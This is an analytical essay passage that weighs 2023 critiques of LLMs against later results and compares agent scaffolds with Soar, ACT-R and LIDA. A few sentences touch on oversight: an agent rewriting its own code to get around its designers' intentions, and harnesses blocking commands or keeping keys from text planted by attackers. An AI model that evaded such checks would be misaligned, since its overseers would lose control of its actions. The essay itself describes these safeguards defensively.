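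Goertzel's second complaint was that LLMs have weak models of the world. He acknowledged an impressive exception, OthelloGPT, a network that learned from the moves of many Othello games without any description of the board. Researchers trained a second network to guess the board position from OthelloGPT's internal activity. The second network succeeded, so OthelloGPT must have been keeping track of the pieces. But Goertzel pointed out that an Othello board is tiny and that the games covered it thoroughly. ChatGPT did badly in less familiar settings. It got fewer than half of the questions right on StepGame, a test of spatial reasoning, and it could explain how to solve a physics equation and then fail to solve one.

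Results on ARC-AGI-3 directly challenge this claim. The AGI Society says the benchmark requires an agent to build models of unfamiliar environments, and GPT-6 Astra got a nearly perfect score with the adapter. But these environments are small and simple, which was also Goertzel's objection to OthelloGPT. A stranger's kitchen would be a much harder test, because nobody could list everything in it that might matter.

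Goertzel also doubted that LLMs understand other minds. In a typical puzzle, Sam finds an opaque bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". A system that understands her situation should say that she expects chocolate. Michal Kosinski found that GPT-3.5 solved 92% of such puzzles, about as many as nine-year-olds do. Goertzel replied that the model's training data probably included many similar puzzles. On another set of questions, about what people believe and what is true, GPT-4 got only 60% right.

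Both results are now weak evidence because they concern models replaced long ago. GPT-4.5's success in the five-minute Turing test suggests that a later model could predict what an interrogator expected a person to say, but a well-chosen persona explains much of that result. Puzzles unlike any already published would be more informative.

### How errors multiply

Goertzel thought the most basic limits showed up in long chains of reasoning. In one of his examples, ChatGPT used a sound method, wrote a correct first equation, and then concluded that the greatest common divisor of 18 and another number was 5, which does not divide 18. At the 2023 AGI conference, the logician Selmer Bringsjord showed that GPT-4 could not find a number n such that, if n is prime, then every positive integer is prime. Any number that isn't prime will do, such as 4, because an "if" statement is true whenever its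 condition is false. By that September, GPT-4 could answer this question with a tool for running code. Even with such tools, no system had scored above 36% on SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems.

According to Goertzel, nonsense "compounds multiplicatively" through the stages of an argument, since one bad step usually makes everything after it useless. Voss, in *LLMs are not the Path to AGI*, puts numbers on this. If each step is right 95% of the time, the chance of getting eight steps right is

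0.95<sup>8</sup> ≈ 0.66.

For 100 steps it is

0.95<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.006,

or 0.6%. A model would need to be about 99.3% reliable at each step to have an even chance of completing all 100.

This calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake. Suppose instead that a checker looks at each step, passes every correct one and catches 95% of the wrong ones, and that the model tries again whenever the checker rejects a step. Each attempt then has three possible outcomes:

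- The step is right and the checker passes it, with a probability of 0.95.
- The step is wrong and the checker rejects it, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.
- The step is wrong and the checker misses the error, with a probability of 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

Rejected steps do no harm, because the model replaces them. Among the steps that the checker passes, the proportion that are right is

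0.95 / (0.95 + 0.0025) ≈ 0.9974.

The chance that all 100 steps are right is 0.9974<sup>100</sup>, or about 77%, and the model needs only about 105 attempts to complete them.

The table shows the chance of completing 100 steps without an error for different models and checkers.

| Reliability of each step | No checker | Catches 50% of errors | Catches 95% | Catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 29% | 78% |
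| 95% | 0.6% | 7% | 77% | 95% |
| 99% | 37% | 60% | 95% | 99% |

A good checker can matter more than a good model. With a checker that catches 99% of errors, a model that gets one step in five wrong succeeds twice as often as an unchecked model that is 99% reliable.

Retrying only helps if the model can get the step right on another attempt. If it can never get 2% of steps right, a chain of 100 steps has a 13% chance of containing none of them, however good the checker is. An LLM that checks its own work may also repeat the misunderstanding that caused the error. And some steps are hard to undo. Voss's example is customer support, where an agent that has refunded the wrong customer cannot simply try again.

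Goertzel described a method in which GPT-4 wrote programs to test its own answers, which raised its score on a set of maths problems from 54% to 84%. He thought such methods would improve many practical applications but would not be enough for real work in science, economics or philosophy.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the PhD level

Goertzel went further in the same paper, saying it felt "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, would reach human-level complex reasoning, which he put at "the PhD research level, let's say". He added that exactly how far transformers could go was an open question.

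Many people who followed AI closely were also cautious. In July 2025, after an AI had reached gold-medal standard in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote that it was obviously not yet clear that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025). He listed possible obstacles including long-term planning, consistency and a lack of training data.

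By August 2026, AI had reached the level that Goertzel named. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) described its results as "at the level of PhD researchers", but the models as nowhere near as capable as experienced mathematicians. In May, for example, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Claude had also tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, though Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported significant progress on a related problem.

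Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The proof was roughly 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main library certified it as correct. Luke Sernau and his collaborators have since reduced it to about 76,000 lines.

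Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI separately published computer-checked proofs of another famous conjecture, Leslie Valiant's 1979 proposal that two classes of algebraic problems, VP and VNP, differ in difficulty. The conjecture is related to the better-known question of whether P equals NP.

Claude's part in this work was well above the level that Goertzel had set, though his defenders could object that it had human help. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Alpöge described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". VentureBeat says that human researchers still choose the problems and supply the initial strategies. But PhD students also get problems and strategies from their supervisors, and nobody concludes that they cannot do research.

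Another defence is to credit the tools that LLMs use. A speaker in a World Science Festival discussion argued that the software around an LLM "is really symbolic AI", and that most recent progress has come from such additions. Even if that is right, it doesn't save Goertzel's claim, because he defined the systems he was criticising to include those in which an LLM directs other software, such as the calculation program Wolfram Alpha. He excluded only systems in which the LLM is neither the main source of intelligence nor the main coordinator, and future systems with radically new designs. On The Jim Rutt Show's *Ben Goertzel on Generative AI vs. AGI*, he described OpenAI's approach as a group of LLMs serving as the "integration hub" for everything else. An LLM that writes a proof and uses Lean to check it falls within his definition.

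The argument about multiplying errors was still partly right. If an LLM had written the shorter proof alone, with a 99.99% chance of getting each line right, the chance that all 76,000 lines were right would have been only about 1 in 2,000. This is a rough illustration, because lines of Lean are not independent steps of equal difficulty, but it shows why an unchecked proof of this length would have deserved little trust. Goertzel underestimated how much a strict checker could help a good enough model.

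Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the statement means what people think it means. For the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement matched a version mathematicians had already vetted. For VP and VNP, only AI readers had compared the formal statements with the original mathematics, according to Anthropic's paper.

Results are harder to settle in physics than in mathematics because no program can check every step. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran proposed a quantum theory of gravity after working with GPT-6 Astra through about 400 million tokens. The paper reproduces some known formulas, including one for black hole entropy, but physicists are still disputing it. Goertzel's claim was wrong about mathematics, but it remains harder to judge in science, economics and philosophy, which lack such a check.

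### Whether the results are original

Goertzel also complained that LLMs were banal. He asked ChatGPT for a poem in the style of the 1950s Beat poets and received tidy verses about smoky rooms and saxophones. He then asked for something less clichéd, but the next attempt was no better. Asked for a quirky advertisement, ChatGPT wrote that Toronto is "as diverse as your favorite playlist". He again blamed text prediction, because the most probable continuation is seldom the most interesting.

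His colleague Alexey Potapov offered a more precise version of this criticism. An image generator can draw a "cat dragon" by blending the looks of cats and dragons. Working out how a spacecraft could use a planet's gravity to change course requires understanding both spacecraft and gravity and combining the ideas. Potapov thought neural networks could only do the blending.

The mathematical results are strong evidence against the view that deep learning only blends surface features of known examples. The unit distance conjecture proposed a limit on how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. To disprove it, the AI had to find arrangements that exceeded this limit, which people had failed to do for 80 years. Blending features of known arrangements would hardly have been enough.

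Aschieri, in *WHAT IS CREATIVITY?*, sets a different limit. He grants that current AI has abundant "analytic" intelligence, which solves problems by analysing and modifying known concepts, but questions whether it has "synthetic" intelligence, which creates new concepts that are general and worthwhile in themselves. People formulated the Riemann hypothesis, the unit distance conjecture and Valiant's conjecture long before AI worked on them, so solving them is not evidence that AI can come up with such ideas. This is a very high standard, since most mathematicians never introduce a concept that their field adopts. Goertzel had set his limit lower, at the level of a PhD.

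None of this shows that LLMs write better poems. Because programs cannot check the quality of a poem as they can check a proof, developers have no equally reliable way to reward good poetry. In the interview with Shapira, Goertzel said that companies were not trying to solve the problem because they could make money without much creativity.

### Learning after training

Goertzel's last argument in 2023 was that LLMs had no lasting memory and could not pursue goals over time. They responded when prompted, which made them programs rather than agents under a distinction that Stan Franklin, the designer of LIDA, drew in 1996. AutoGPT, an early scaffold, prompted GPT-4 to plan how to reach a user's goal and then carry out each step, but Goertzel considered it extremely simplistic. He also thought that a mind's goals should arise from its own experience and change as it develops.

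Agents have improved considerably since AutoGPT, and Goertzel notes that Claude and OpenAI's products now carry some information from one session to the next. It is less clear that anyone needs an AI whose goals develop like a person's. A company that assigns an AI to its accounts would not want it to lose interest in them and pursue something else.

Continual learning, which means lasting improvement from experience during use without a separate round of training, is a more serious gap. This is difficult for LLMs because the same weights support many abilities. Suppose a weight works best at 2 for French and at 5 for chess. If a developer trains a model on French and later only on chess, the weight moves towards 5 and the model's French gets worse. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. To avoid it, developers mix material for different abilities in one long training run and then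 freeze the weights. Voss puts the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million, so a company cannot repeat the training run whenever a user corrects a mistake.

Goertzel contrasts this with the brain, which learns and acts at the same time. NARS also changes its beliefs as it works, and in the pole-balancing experiment it was the only learner that did about as well as before when the original conditions returned. Wang regards lifelong adaptation as part of what intelligence is. The critics' own designs try to provide this kind of learning, but so far only on a small scale.

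LLM developers mostly rely on two substitutes for updating the model itself. They give it a longer text to work from, or they store information outside it and retrieve the relevant parts. Voss objects that long texts are slow and expensive to process, that retrieval can miss things, and that neither method changes the model. An AI that wrote 500 words of notes each working day in a company's accounts department would have about 125,000 words after a year. It could search them for a supplier's name, but it might never look up a note whose relevance it did not recognise, whereas an experienced accountant would notice that an invoice looked odd before knowing why.

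These substitutes can still work very well within a single task. GPT-6 Astra scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter because it kept its earlier reasoning, with no change to its weights. That result covers games with clear goals, and it does not show whether an LLM can steadily improve at a job over a year.

AI researchers outside the AGI community disagree about how hard the problem is. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* recounts that in June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called it a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said there was some evidence that it was easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With less than a month of the year left, the usual arrangement is still a frozen model with some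 form of outside memory.

### Consistency and vision

Voss also calls LLMs inherently unreliable, and one form of unreliability is inconsistency. Goertzel cites Meta's Llama 2, which sometimes gave an absurd and offensive answer to a question about the neural-network researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The answer could change when the question was reworded, or even when it was repeated in exactly the same words.

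A benchmark that gives a model one try at each question cannot distinguish such errors from permanent gaps in the model's ability. Suppose a model gets 97% of the questions right. If it always failed on the same 3%, it would still score 97% when it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. If its errors were random, its score would fall to about 86%.

Random errors are easier to fix than permanent ones. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority answer from three tries will be right about 99.7% of the time. Voting helps less when a slight rewording makes the model give the same wrong answer every time. Llama 2 is an old model, so its behaviour does not show how consistent current models are.

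Vision is another possible weakness. Goertzel warned in 2023 that AI was poor at using knowledge to guide perception, for example in bad light or when part of an object is hidden. Developers had mostly joined separate text and image models, though he thought they might soon overcome the problem. ARC-AGI-3 is a poor test of this ability because its graphics are so simple. Questions about partly hidden objects in photographs of cluttered rooms would be a better test. Failure would not confirm Goertzel's 2015 theory, since a model could misread a picture for many reasons besides not breaking it down into parts.

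### Learning from little data

Another old criticism is that neural networks need far too many examples. Goertzel wrote that an LLM can learn abstract ideas, but only with "quite a lot of repetitive data". Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in 20 years, while Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as much.

Part of this gap comes from differences in starting point and subject matter, not learning ability. As Goertzel himself explains, evolution has prepared people to learn quickly about faces, solid objects and one another, while an LLM starts from random weights. The LLM also has to learn law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no single person does.

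A trained LLM can also pick up a new task quickly. Goertzel's team wanted to turn music requests into labels that a search engine could use, so they showed an LLM four examples, such as a request for mellow reggae with the labels "feelGood", "relaxed" and "groovy". The LLM could then label a request for jazzy guitar solos over a heavy metal rhythm. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on most levels, even though the games were new to it.

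The criticism therefore applies mainly to training. It still matters for subjects with little text, and Voss gives the example of information specific to one company. A model can use such information immediately if it fits in the prompt, but will need it again next time.

### What the critics say now

Goertzel still expects LLMs to need a lot of help to reach AGI. He told Shapira that he stands between people who consider LLMs a dead end and people who expect them to become AGI with a few additions. He thinks an LLM works best as a "knowledge oracle" that another system consults, the role he intends for it in Hyperon. He also thinks giving an LLM external memory is a sensible way to improve a product but not a way to build AGI.

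Goertzel expects AGI soon, whichever approach gets there. Early in 2026, Electronic Specifier's *Nine predictions for AI in 2026, from the father of AGI* reported his best guess of 2027–28 and his view that scaling up current LLMs probably wouldn't be enough. By mid-year his estimate was 2029, with a range of about 2027 to 2032. In September, Goertzel (2026) wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that the technology had come close enough to human-level generality to turn a few philosophers' worries into a mass phenomenon. Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, brought his own long-standing forecast forward in November, according to VentureBeat.

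Goertzel has also written of a "post-LLM, post-scaling AGI moment", but November's results make it hard to believe that progress with LLMs has already ended.

Voss defines AGI as a system that learns by itself, in real time, to do any mental work a competent person can, including discovering new knowledge. LLM systems have now made discoveries, but they do not learn in the way he requires. His essay on LLMs uses GPT-4 as its example, so its complaints about accuracy are out of date, but its point about frozen weights still holds. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss says his approach has none of the limitations of statistical systems trained on big data. He has a company to promote, and his essay on LLMs gives no test results for the alternative it recommends.

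Wang's complaint that an LLM's reasoning lacks validity and a justification others can inspect does not apply to a Lean proof, which anyone with a computer can check. But the mathematician David Bessis argues, as Physics World reports, that such proofs may bring less insight because people cannot always follow them. Alpöge's 17 million lines came without an ordinary paper, although readable explanations are starting to appear. His objection is about what mathematicians want from a proof, and an LLM could answer it by writing better explanations.

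Continual learning is the criticism all three men share, but a solution would not necessarily favour their designs. In 2023 Goertzel listed improvements that LLM companies could make without changing to a different kind of AI. They included outside memory and better use of tools, both of which have arrived, and updating a network's weights as new data comes in. If a company manages this with an otherwise ordinary LLM, that would be an incremental improvement by his own list. He now says it will take better learning algorithms. If those replace the standard way of training neural networks, the result would fall outside his definition of an LLM system, and he could fairly say he had been right.

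## What agent scaffolds share with the older architectures

Agent scaffolds supply much of what an LLM lacks on its own, including lasting notes, tools and a loop for acting. Many of these parts have counterparts in Soar, ACT-R and LIDA. Some researchers borrowed them deliberately, while the engineers behind current products mostly say they arrived at them by solving practical problems. Scaffolds resemble the older architectures most in how they store information and least in how they decide what to do next.

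### The CoALA framework

*Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) drew the most explicit link between the two traditions. It proposes CoALA, a general plan for building agents around LLMs that borrows heavily from Soar.

They begin with the origin of production rules in the 1940s, as a way of rewriting strings of symbols. The rules alone do not determine which one to apply, so a program also needs an order of priority. These three rules, tried from the top each time, divide a row of strokes by five:

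1. If at least five strokes follow a star, replace the star and five strokes with one stroke and a star.
2. If there is a star, stop.
3. Put a star at the start.

With 11 strokes, rule 3 adds the star and rule 1 applies twice. Rule 2 then stops the program with two strokes before the star and one after it, which means 2 remainder 1.

An LLM also extends strings, turning a prompt X into X followed by a continuation Y with probability P(Y | X). Sumers and colleagues therefore call an LLM a probabilistic production system. It needs no hand-written rules and accepts any text, but its behaviour is partly random and people cannot read its weights as they would a rule. Prompts help control it. An example in the prompt makes some continuations more likely, and a program can call the model several times, for instance to answer a question, criticise the answer and then improve it.

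The analogy between LLMs and production rules is loose, because an LLM has no separate rules that a programmer could delete one at a time, as in Soar. The analogy is more useful as a guide to designing agents. Production rules needed memory and control around them before they could run an agent, and LLMs may need the same.

CoALA has the same four kinds of memory as Soar, which are working, episodic, semantic and procedural. Its working memory holds more than the text the LLM receives, because the scaffold builds each prompt from only part of it. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) instead treats the context window, the text a model can take in at once, as the counterpart of working memory. In CoALA, procedural memory includes the LLM's weights and the agent's code. Sumers and colleagues consider it the riskiest memory for an agent to change, since an agent that rewrites its own code could introduce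 bugs or get around its designers' intentions.

The framework divides actions into external ones, which affect a robot, a person or software, and internal ones. The three internal actions are retrieval, which copies information from long-term memory into working memory; learning, which writes information to long-term memory; and reasoning, which calls the LLM to produce new information from working memory. Reasoning is the main departure from Soar because it replaces handwritten rules.

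In each cycle, the agent proposes actions, evaluates them, selects one and carries it out. A robot looking for a cup might ask the LLM for likely places and get the kitchen, the meeting room and the dishwasher. In a second call, the LLM might put the chances of finding the cup in those places at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, and the scaffold would send the robot to the meeting room.

Few agents did all this in 2023. Sumers and colleagues classified five, and none combined Soar's long-term memories with its way of comparing actions. SayCan, a kitchen robot, rated 551 fixed skills but did not propose new ones. ReAct, Voyager and Generative Agents proposed an action without rating alternatives. Only Tree of Thoughts proposed, evaluated and selected actions, but it worked on self-contained problems such as crosswords and had no long-term memory.

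### A coding task in a current agent

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (September 2025) defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery after they change their address.

Claude Code first loads a memory file called CLAUDE.md, which might explain how to run the shop's tests and mention that all prices are in pence. Soar keeps facts like these in semantic memory and retrieves one only when a rule requests it, whereas Claude Code loads the whole file whether or not the task needs it.

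The agent may also have skills, which correspond to procedural memory. *EvoSkill* (2026) describes the format, which Claude Code and several other harnesses use. Each skill is a folder with written instructions and sometimes scripts. The agent starts with only a short description of each skill and reads the full instructions when it needs them. It can run a script without loading its code into the context. A skill resembles a production rule in that its description indicates when to use it and its instructions explain what to do. But the LLM judges whether the description fits, while Soar checks a rule's conditions exactly.

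Next, the model searches the shop's files for code that deals with delivery. This search could count as retrieving a memory or as observing the environment. Sumers and colleagues suggest deciding by who controls the information, so notes that only the agent can change would be part of its memory, while files that the developer's colleagues also edit would be part of its environment.

The model then writes a change to the code. The harness applies the change in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, and adds the test results to the context. These two steps match the output and input phases of Soar's decision cycle. If a test fails, the model reads the error message and tries again.

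If a shop's code calculates delivery charges in dozens of places, a lead agent can send a sub-agent to find them all. The sub-agent has its own context and may use tens of thousands of tokens, but it often returns a summary of only 1,000 to 2,000. Soar's substates are also separate workspaces that return a result. Soar creates a substate automatically when it cannot choose a step, gives it access to everything in the original state, and stores the result as a rule. A sub-agent, by contrast, runs only when the model or harness starts it, and it may lack information that the lead agent did not pass on.

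A long task eventually fills the context window. Even before then, according to Anthropic, models recall information less accurately as the context grows. One cause is that a context ten times longer has about 100 times as many pairs of tokens for the network to relate. When the window is nearly full, Claude Code uses a process Anthropic calls compaction, in which the model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unsolved bugs but drops repetitive output. The agent then continues with this summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic also offers developers a milder option that deletes only old tool results.

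ACT-R's activation similarly favours what the system has used recently. But an old fact in ACT-R stays in memory and can become accessible again when the context is right, whereas a detail missing from a summary is lost unless the harness has kept it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes keeping a complete log of the session outside the context window. The agent can reread part of it, such as the events just before a bad edit. The log is a form of episodic memory, but the agent picks events by their position, whereas Soar finds past episodes by their content.

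When the bug is fixed, the agent can note that changing an address triggers a second price calculation, then read the note in a later session. In CoALA's terms this is learning, even though the model's weights don't change. Anthropic has since introduced "dreaming", which helps Claude organise its memory and correct mistakes in it.

OpenAI's Agents SDK and Microsoft's Agent Framework have similar parts. According to *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, developers can use either one to pass work from one agent to another, require a person's approval and resume an interrupted run.

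### How agents forget

The best-known early design for an LLM agent's memory came from Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*. They filled a small simulated town with 25 characters, all run by GPT-3.5. Each character had a long list of memories in plain English, such as "the refrigerator is empty". The list was too long for a prompt, so the scaffold scored each memory and included the best ones:

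score = recency + importance + relevance.

For importance, the LLM rated each new memory from 1 to 10, giving 2 to cleaning a room and 8 to asking someone on a date. Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. Recency was 0.995<sup>t</sup>, where t is the number of game hours since the character last retrieved the memory. The scaffold then rescaled each term to run from 0 to 1.

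ACT-R's activation also depends on recency and context, but uses a different curve. Each use adds t<sup>−0.5</sup> to the sum in its base-level formula. In the table, t is in hours for both curves so that they start at about the same value.

| Hours since last use | Generative Agents | ACT-R, one use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| 100 | 0.606 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 0.032 |

ACT-R's memories fade much faster at first than they would under exponential decay, and much more slowly later. The exponential curve halves every 138 hours, however old the memory is. ACT-R's power law halves whenever the time since use quadruples, so starting one hour after use, the first halving takes three hours and the next takes 12. The curves cross at about 650 hours, or 27 days. After that, a memory is more likely to be retrieved under ACT-R's rule.

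ACT-R and Generative Agents perhaps differ more in how they treat repetition. ACT-R adds up all past uses of a memory, so ten uses about 100 hours ago contribute as much as one use an hour ago. Generative Agents counts only the latest retrieval. If a character had thought about her sister every day for years, that memory would get the same recency score as a stranger's name she had last retrieved at the same moment, though the importance rating might make up for this.

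Park and colleagues wanted to create believable characters, not a theory of human memory. Their experiment could hardly have shown whether exponential decay or ACT-R's power-law decay was better, because it covered only two game days, over which the exponential falls from 1 to 0.79 in almost a straight line. ACT-R's activation also predicts how long recall takes and when it fails, whereas their scaffold always returned the highest-scoring memories that fit in the prompt.

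*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use the simple score, and *GATSim* (2025), which simulates how people travel around a city, keeps the exponential decay. Human forgetting is closer to ACT-R's curve, but an agent's memory does not have to work like a person's. A coding agent may need a rule from its first day as much as one from this morning, which is a reason to keep such rules in a file like CLAUDE.md, where they do not fade.

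The characters also drew general conclusions from their memories. When the total importance of recent events exceeded 150, the LLM proposed three questions about the latest 100 memories, retrieved evidence and wrote insights, citing the memories behind each one. Before this step, a student named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbour he met most often, although they barely spoke. Afterwards, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research. Soar also links what it learns to its sources, but it traces the rules that fired, whereas the LLM generates its citations as text and could get them wrong.

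The characters in *Generative Agents* drew on the LLM's training as well as their stored memories. One described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, confusing him with the 18th-century economist. A Soar agent would make this mistake only if somebody had stored the fact or a rule had derived it. A scaffold can choose which notes an LLM reads, but it cannot stop the model from mixing in information from its training.

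### Voyager's programs and Soar's chunks

Voyager, another influential agent from 2023, learned to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built it around GPT-4. (The lead author is Guanzhi Wang, not the Pei Wang who designed NARS.)

GPT-4 first proposes a task that suits the agent's current abilities, such as making a stone shovel. The scaffold finds the five saved programs whose descriptions best match the task and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 writes a new program, and the scaffold runs it in the game. If the program fails, GPT-4 receives feedback, for example that the agent needs two more planks, and revises the code. A second copy of GPT-4 checks whether the task is complete. If it is, the scaffold saves the program. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

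Like chunking in Soar, Voyager's skill library turns slow problem-solving into a reusable procedure without changing existing ones. Soar stores a result with the conditions that led to it, while Voyager stores the whole program with a short description. Voyager has no formal test of when a program applies, so GPT-4 has to infer this from the code each time.

Soar's rules can also be narrower than Voyager's programs. The rule that the jug agent learned applies only to jugs holding particular amounts. Voyager prompts GPT-4 to write general, reusable functions, so a program for pouring water could accept any amounts. However, Voyager's programs have a weaker guarantee of correctness. Chunking produces rules that are correct relative to the agent's reasoning, while a Voyager program has worked once, in one place, as judged by another LLM. That judgement was sometimes wrong. For example, the LLM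 could fail to recognise that a piece of spider string meant the agent had beaten a spider.

Wang and colleagues tested Voyager's skill library by putting the agent in a new world with no possessions and giving it four new tasks, with three attempts at each. Voyager succeeded in all 12 attempts with the library and in 11 without it. The library mainly saved time, cutting the average number of rounds per task from 26–36 to 18–21. AutoGPT, an older scaffold, failed all 12 attempts on its own but succeeded in four with Voyager's library. Skills one agent had learned were therefore useful to another, although three attempts per task is a small sample.

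The skills in current products resemble Voyager's library, but people still write most of them, according to *EvoSkill*. The same labour limited Soar, but it is easier with an LLM because an expert can write a skill in ordinary English and doesn't have to cover every case, since the LLM can fill in small gaps. *EvoSkill* tries to automate the work by analysing an agent's failures and writing skills to prevent them.

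### Borrowed ideas and independent solutions

Engineers who had never heard of Soar could arrive at a design with similar parts, so the similarity does not prove that one design came from the other. Any agent that can consider only a little information at once needs a larger store and a way to search it, and an agent that acts in a changing world needs a loop of observing and acting.

The clearest evidence that agent scaffolds descend from the older architectures comes from designers who name the older work and say what it contributed. Sumers and colleagues do this throughout their paper. Park and colleagues also discuss Allen Newell, Soar, ACT-R and TacAir-Soar. They credit the older agents with short-term and long-term memories and a cycle of perceiving, planning and acting, but object that people had to write the agents' procedures by hand. They expected an LLM to overcome this limit.

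Wang and colleagues cite none of the classic architectures, even though Voyager's skill library is one of the closest parallels to Soar's learning. They do cite Generative Agents, so some influence could have reached them indirectly. They say the generality of code led them to represent skills as programs.

Anthropic's engineers cite other precedents for their designs. They compare the parts of Managed Agents to an operating system, which lets programs use files in the same way whatever kind of disk holds them. *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a team of agents in which one builds software and another criticises it, an arrangement inspired by a method of training two neural networks against each other. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* traces files like CLAUDE.md to earlier research on LLM agents, which introduced the principle that an agent should manage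 its own memory. That is plausible, but programmers have long kept project notes in text files, so the idea need not have come from AI research.

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* is the most systematic attempt to distinguish the ideas that recent agents borrowed from older architectures from those developed independently. It compares mechanisms from ten older architectures with the recent systems that implement them most fully, and rates both the evidence for a link and the completeness of the implementation. Only one of the ten entries, for an older theory of agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, includes a documented case of borrowing. The closest matches to Soar, ACT-R and LIDA are rated as similar in structure or function. The ratings are provisional and come from a single coder. A missing citation is also weak evidence that an idea had no influence, because an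 engineer can pick up common terms such as "episodic memory" without reading a paper on Soar.

Researchers still start from the older designs, often rejecting part of them. *Simulating Human Cognition* (2026) cites ACT-R and Soar but criticizes hard-coded production rules as too rigid, and proposes modules that an agent can swap based on how well they perform. *From Language to Action* (2026) examines whether an LLM agent can be the core of a robot's cognitive architecture, with working and episodic memories around it.

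### What did not carry over

The biggest loss in agent scaffolds is a fixed method of choosing actions. A Soar programmer can write a rule that rejects driving into a wall, and the decision procedure will then never select that action. A developer can instruct an LLM agent not to delete customer records, but the instruction is only more text in the prompt, and the model may still propose it. A firm limit has to come from the harness, which can block the command or require a person's approval. Anthropic, for example, keeps passwords and access keys outside the sandbox, so that text planted by an attacker cannot cause the model to read them there.

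A harness that blocks an action does not help the agent find a better one, and it cannot show why the model chose that action. In Soar and ACT-R, a programmer can inspect the preferences or utilities to find the rule or number that determined a choice. An LLM can give reasons for its choice, but these may not be what caused it.

Current agents also have no shared formal language for knowledge. Every algorithm in OpenCog can in principle use the same atoms, and every belief in NARS has a record of its evidence. In Managed Agents, the harness sends a tool a name and an input and gets back a string. The tool could be a database, a phone or a game. This makes it easy to add new tools, which was very hard in the older systems, but nothing in the format prevents contradictions. If one note says that delivery is free above £40 and another says £50, an agent that opens only the first will not detect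 the conflict. NARS would weigh the evidence for both if someone had first translated them into Narsese.

Agent scaffolds reproduce other mechanisms only in part. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* finds agents that diagnose errors, try a solution in a protected copy of their work, or learn from failures. It finds none that, like Soar, identifies the kind of impasse, resolves it in a separate state and saves only the conditions that mattered, all in one process. Many scaffolds also pass messages among agents, but in LIDA the messages must compete for limited space in a workspace before the winner reaches every module. One recent research agent has a limited workspace and a broadcast, but it does not learn from results which content to admit.

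Nobody has shown that restoring these mechanisms would make current agents work better, and the review presents them only as proposals to test. A sensible first test would add Soar's handling of impasses to an ordinary coding agent, keep the model and budget the same, and measure whether the agent stops repeating old mistakes.

### How much the scaffold contributes

In experiments, removing parts of a scaffold had large effects, at least with older models. The Voyager team counted how many different items the agent collected in Minecraft, and the table gives their results as percentages of the full agent's total.

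| Set-up | Items collected (%) |
|---|---|
| Full Voyager with GPT-4 | 100 |
| Best earlier scaffold | 30 |
| No check on whether a task succeeded | 27 |
| GPT-3.5 writes the programs | 18 |
| Random tasks | 7 |

Both the model and the scaffold mattered a great deal. The random tasks lowered performance so much because many were too hard for the agent at that point. The comparison with earlier scaffolds is less fair, since Voyager's team had to adapt them to Minecraft.

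Park and colleagues tested their characters by interviewing them. They asked 100 people to rank the answers by how believable they were, and converted the rankings into ratings. The full agent scored 29.9. It scored 26.9 without reflections, 25.6 also without plans, and 21.2 without stored memories either. Under the rating system's default settings, the full agent's answer would rank above that of the agent without all three about 93% of the time. People playing the characters scored 23.0, but they were ordinary online workers, not actors or writers. The test measured believability, not whether the answers were right or the agents could get work done.

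In a later, more practical comparison, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.5 to build a program for making simple video games, first alone and then as a team of three agents. A planner expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, a generator built them in stages, and an evaluator clicked through the program to look for faults. Before each stage, the generator and evaluator agreed on the criteria for finishing it, including 27 for one stage.

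The model working alone made a game that looked right, but its characters did not respond to the controls. The team's game worked, although the player got stuck behind a wall too high to jump. The team also cost over 20 times as much. This was one example, judged by the engineer who designed the team. A fairer test would have given the lone model the same budget, so that it could make many attempts and keep the best, or spend longer testing one.

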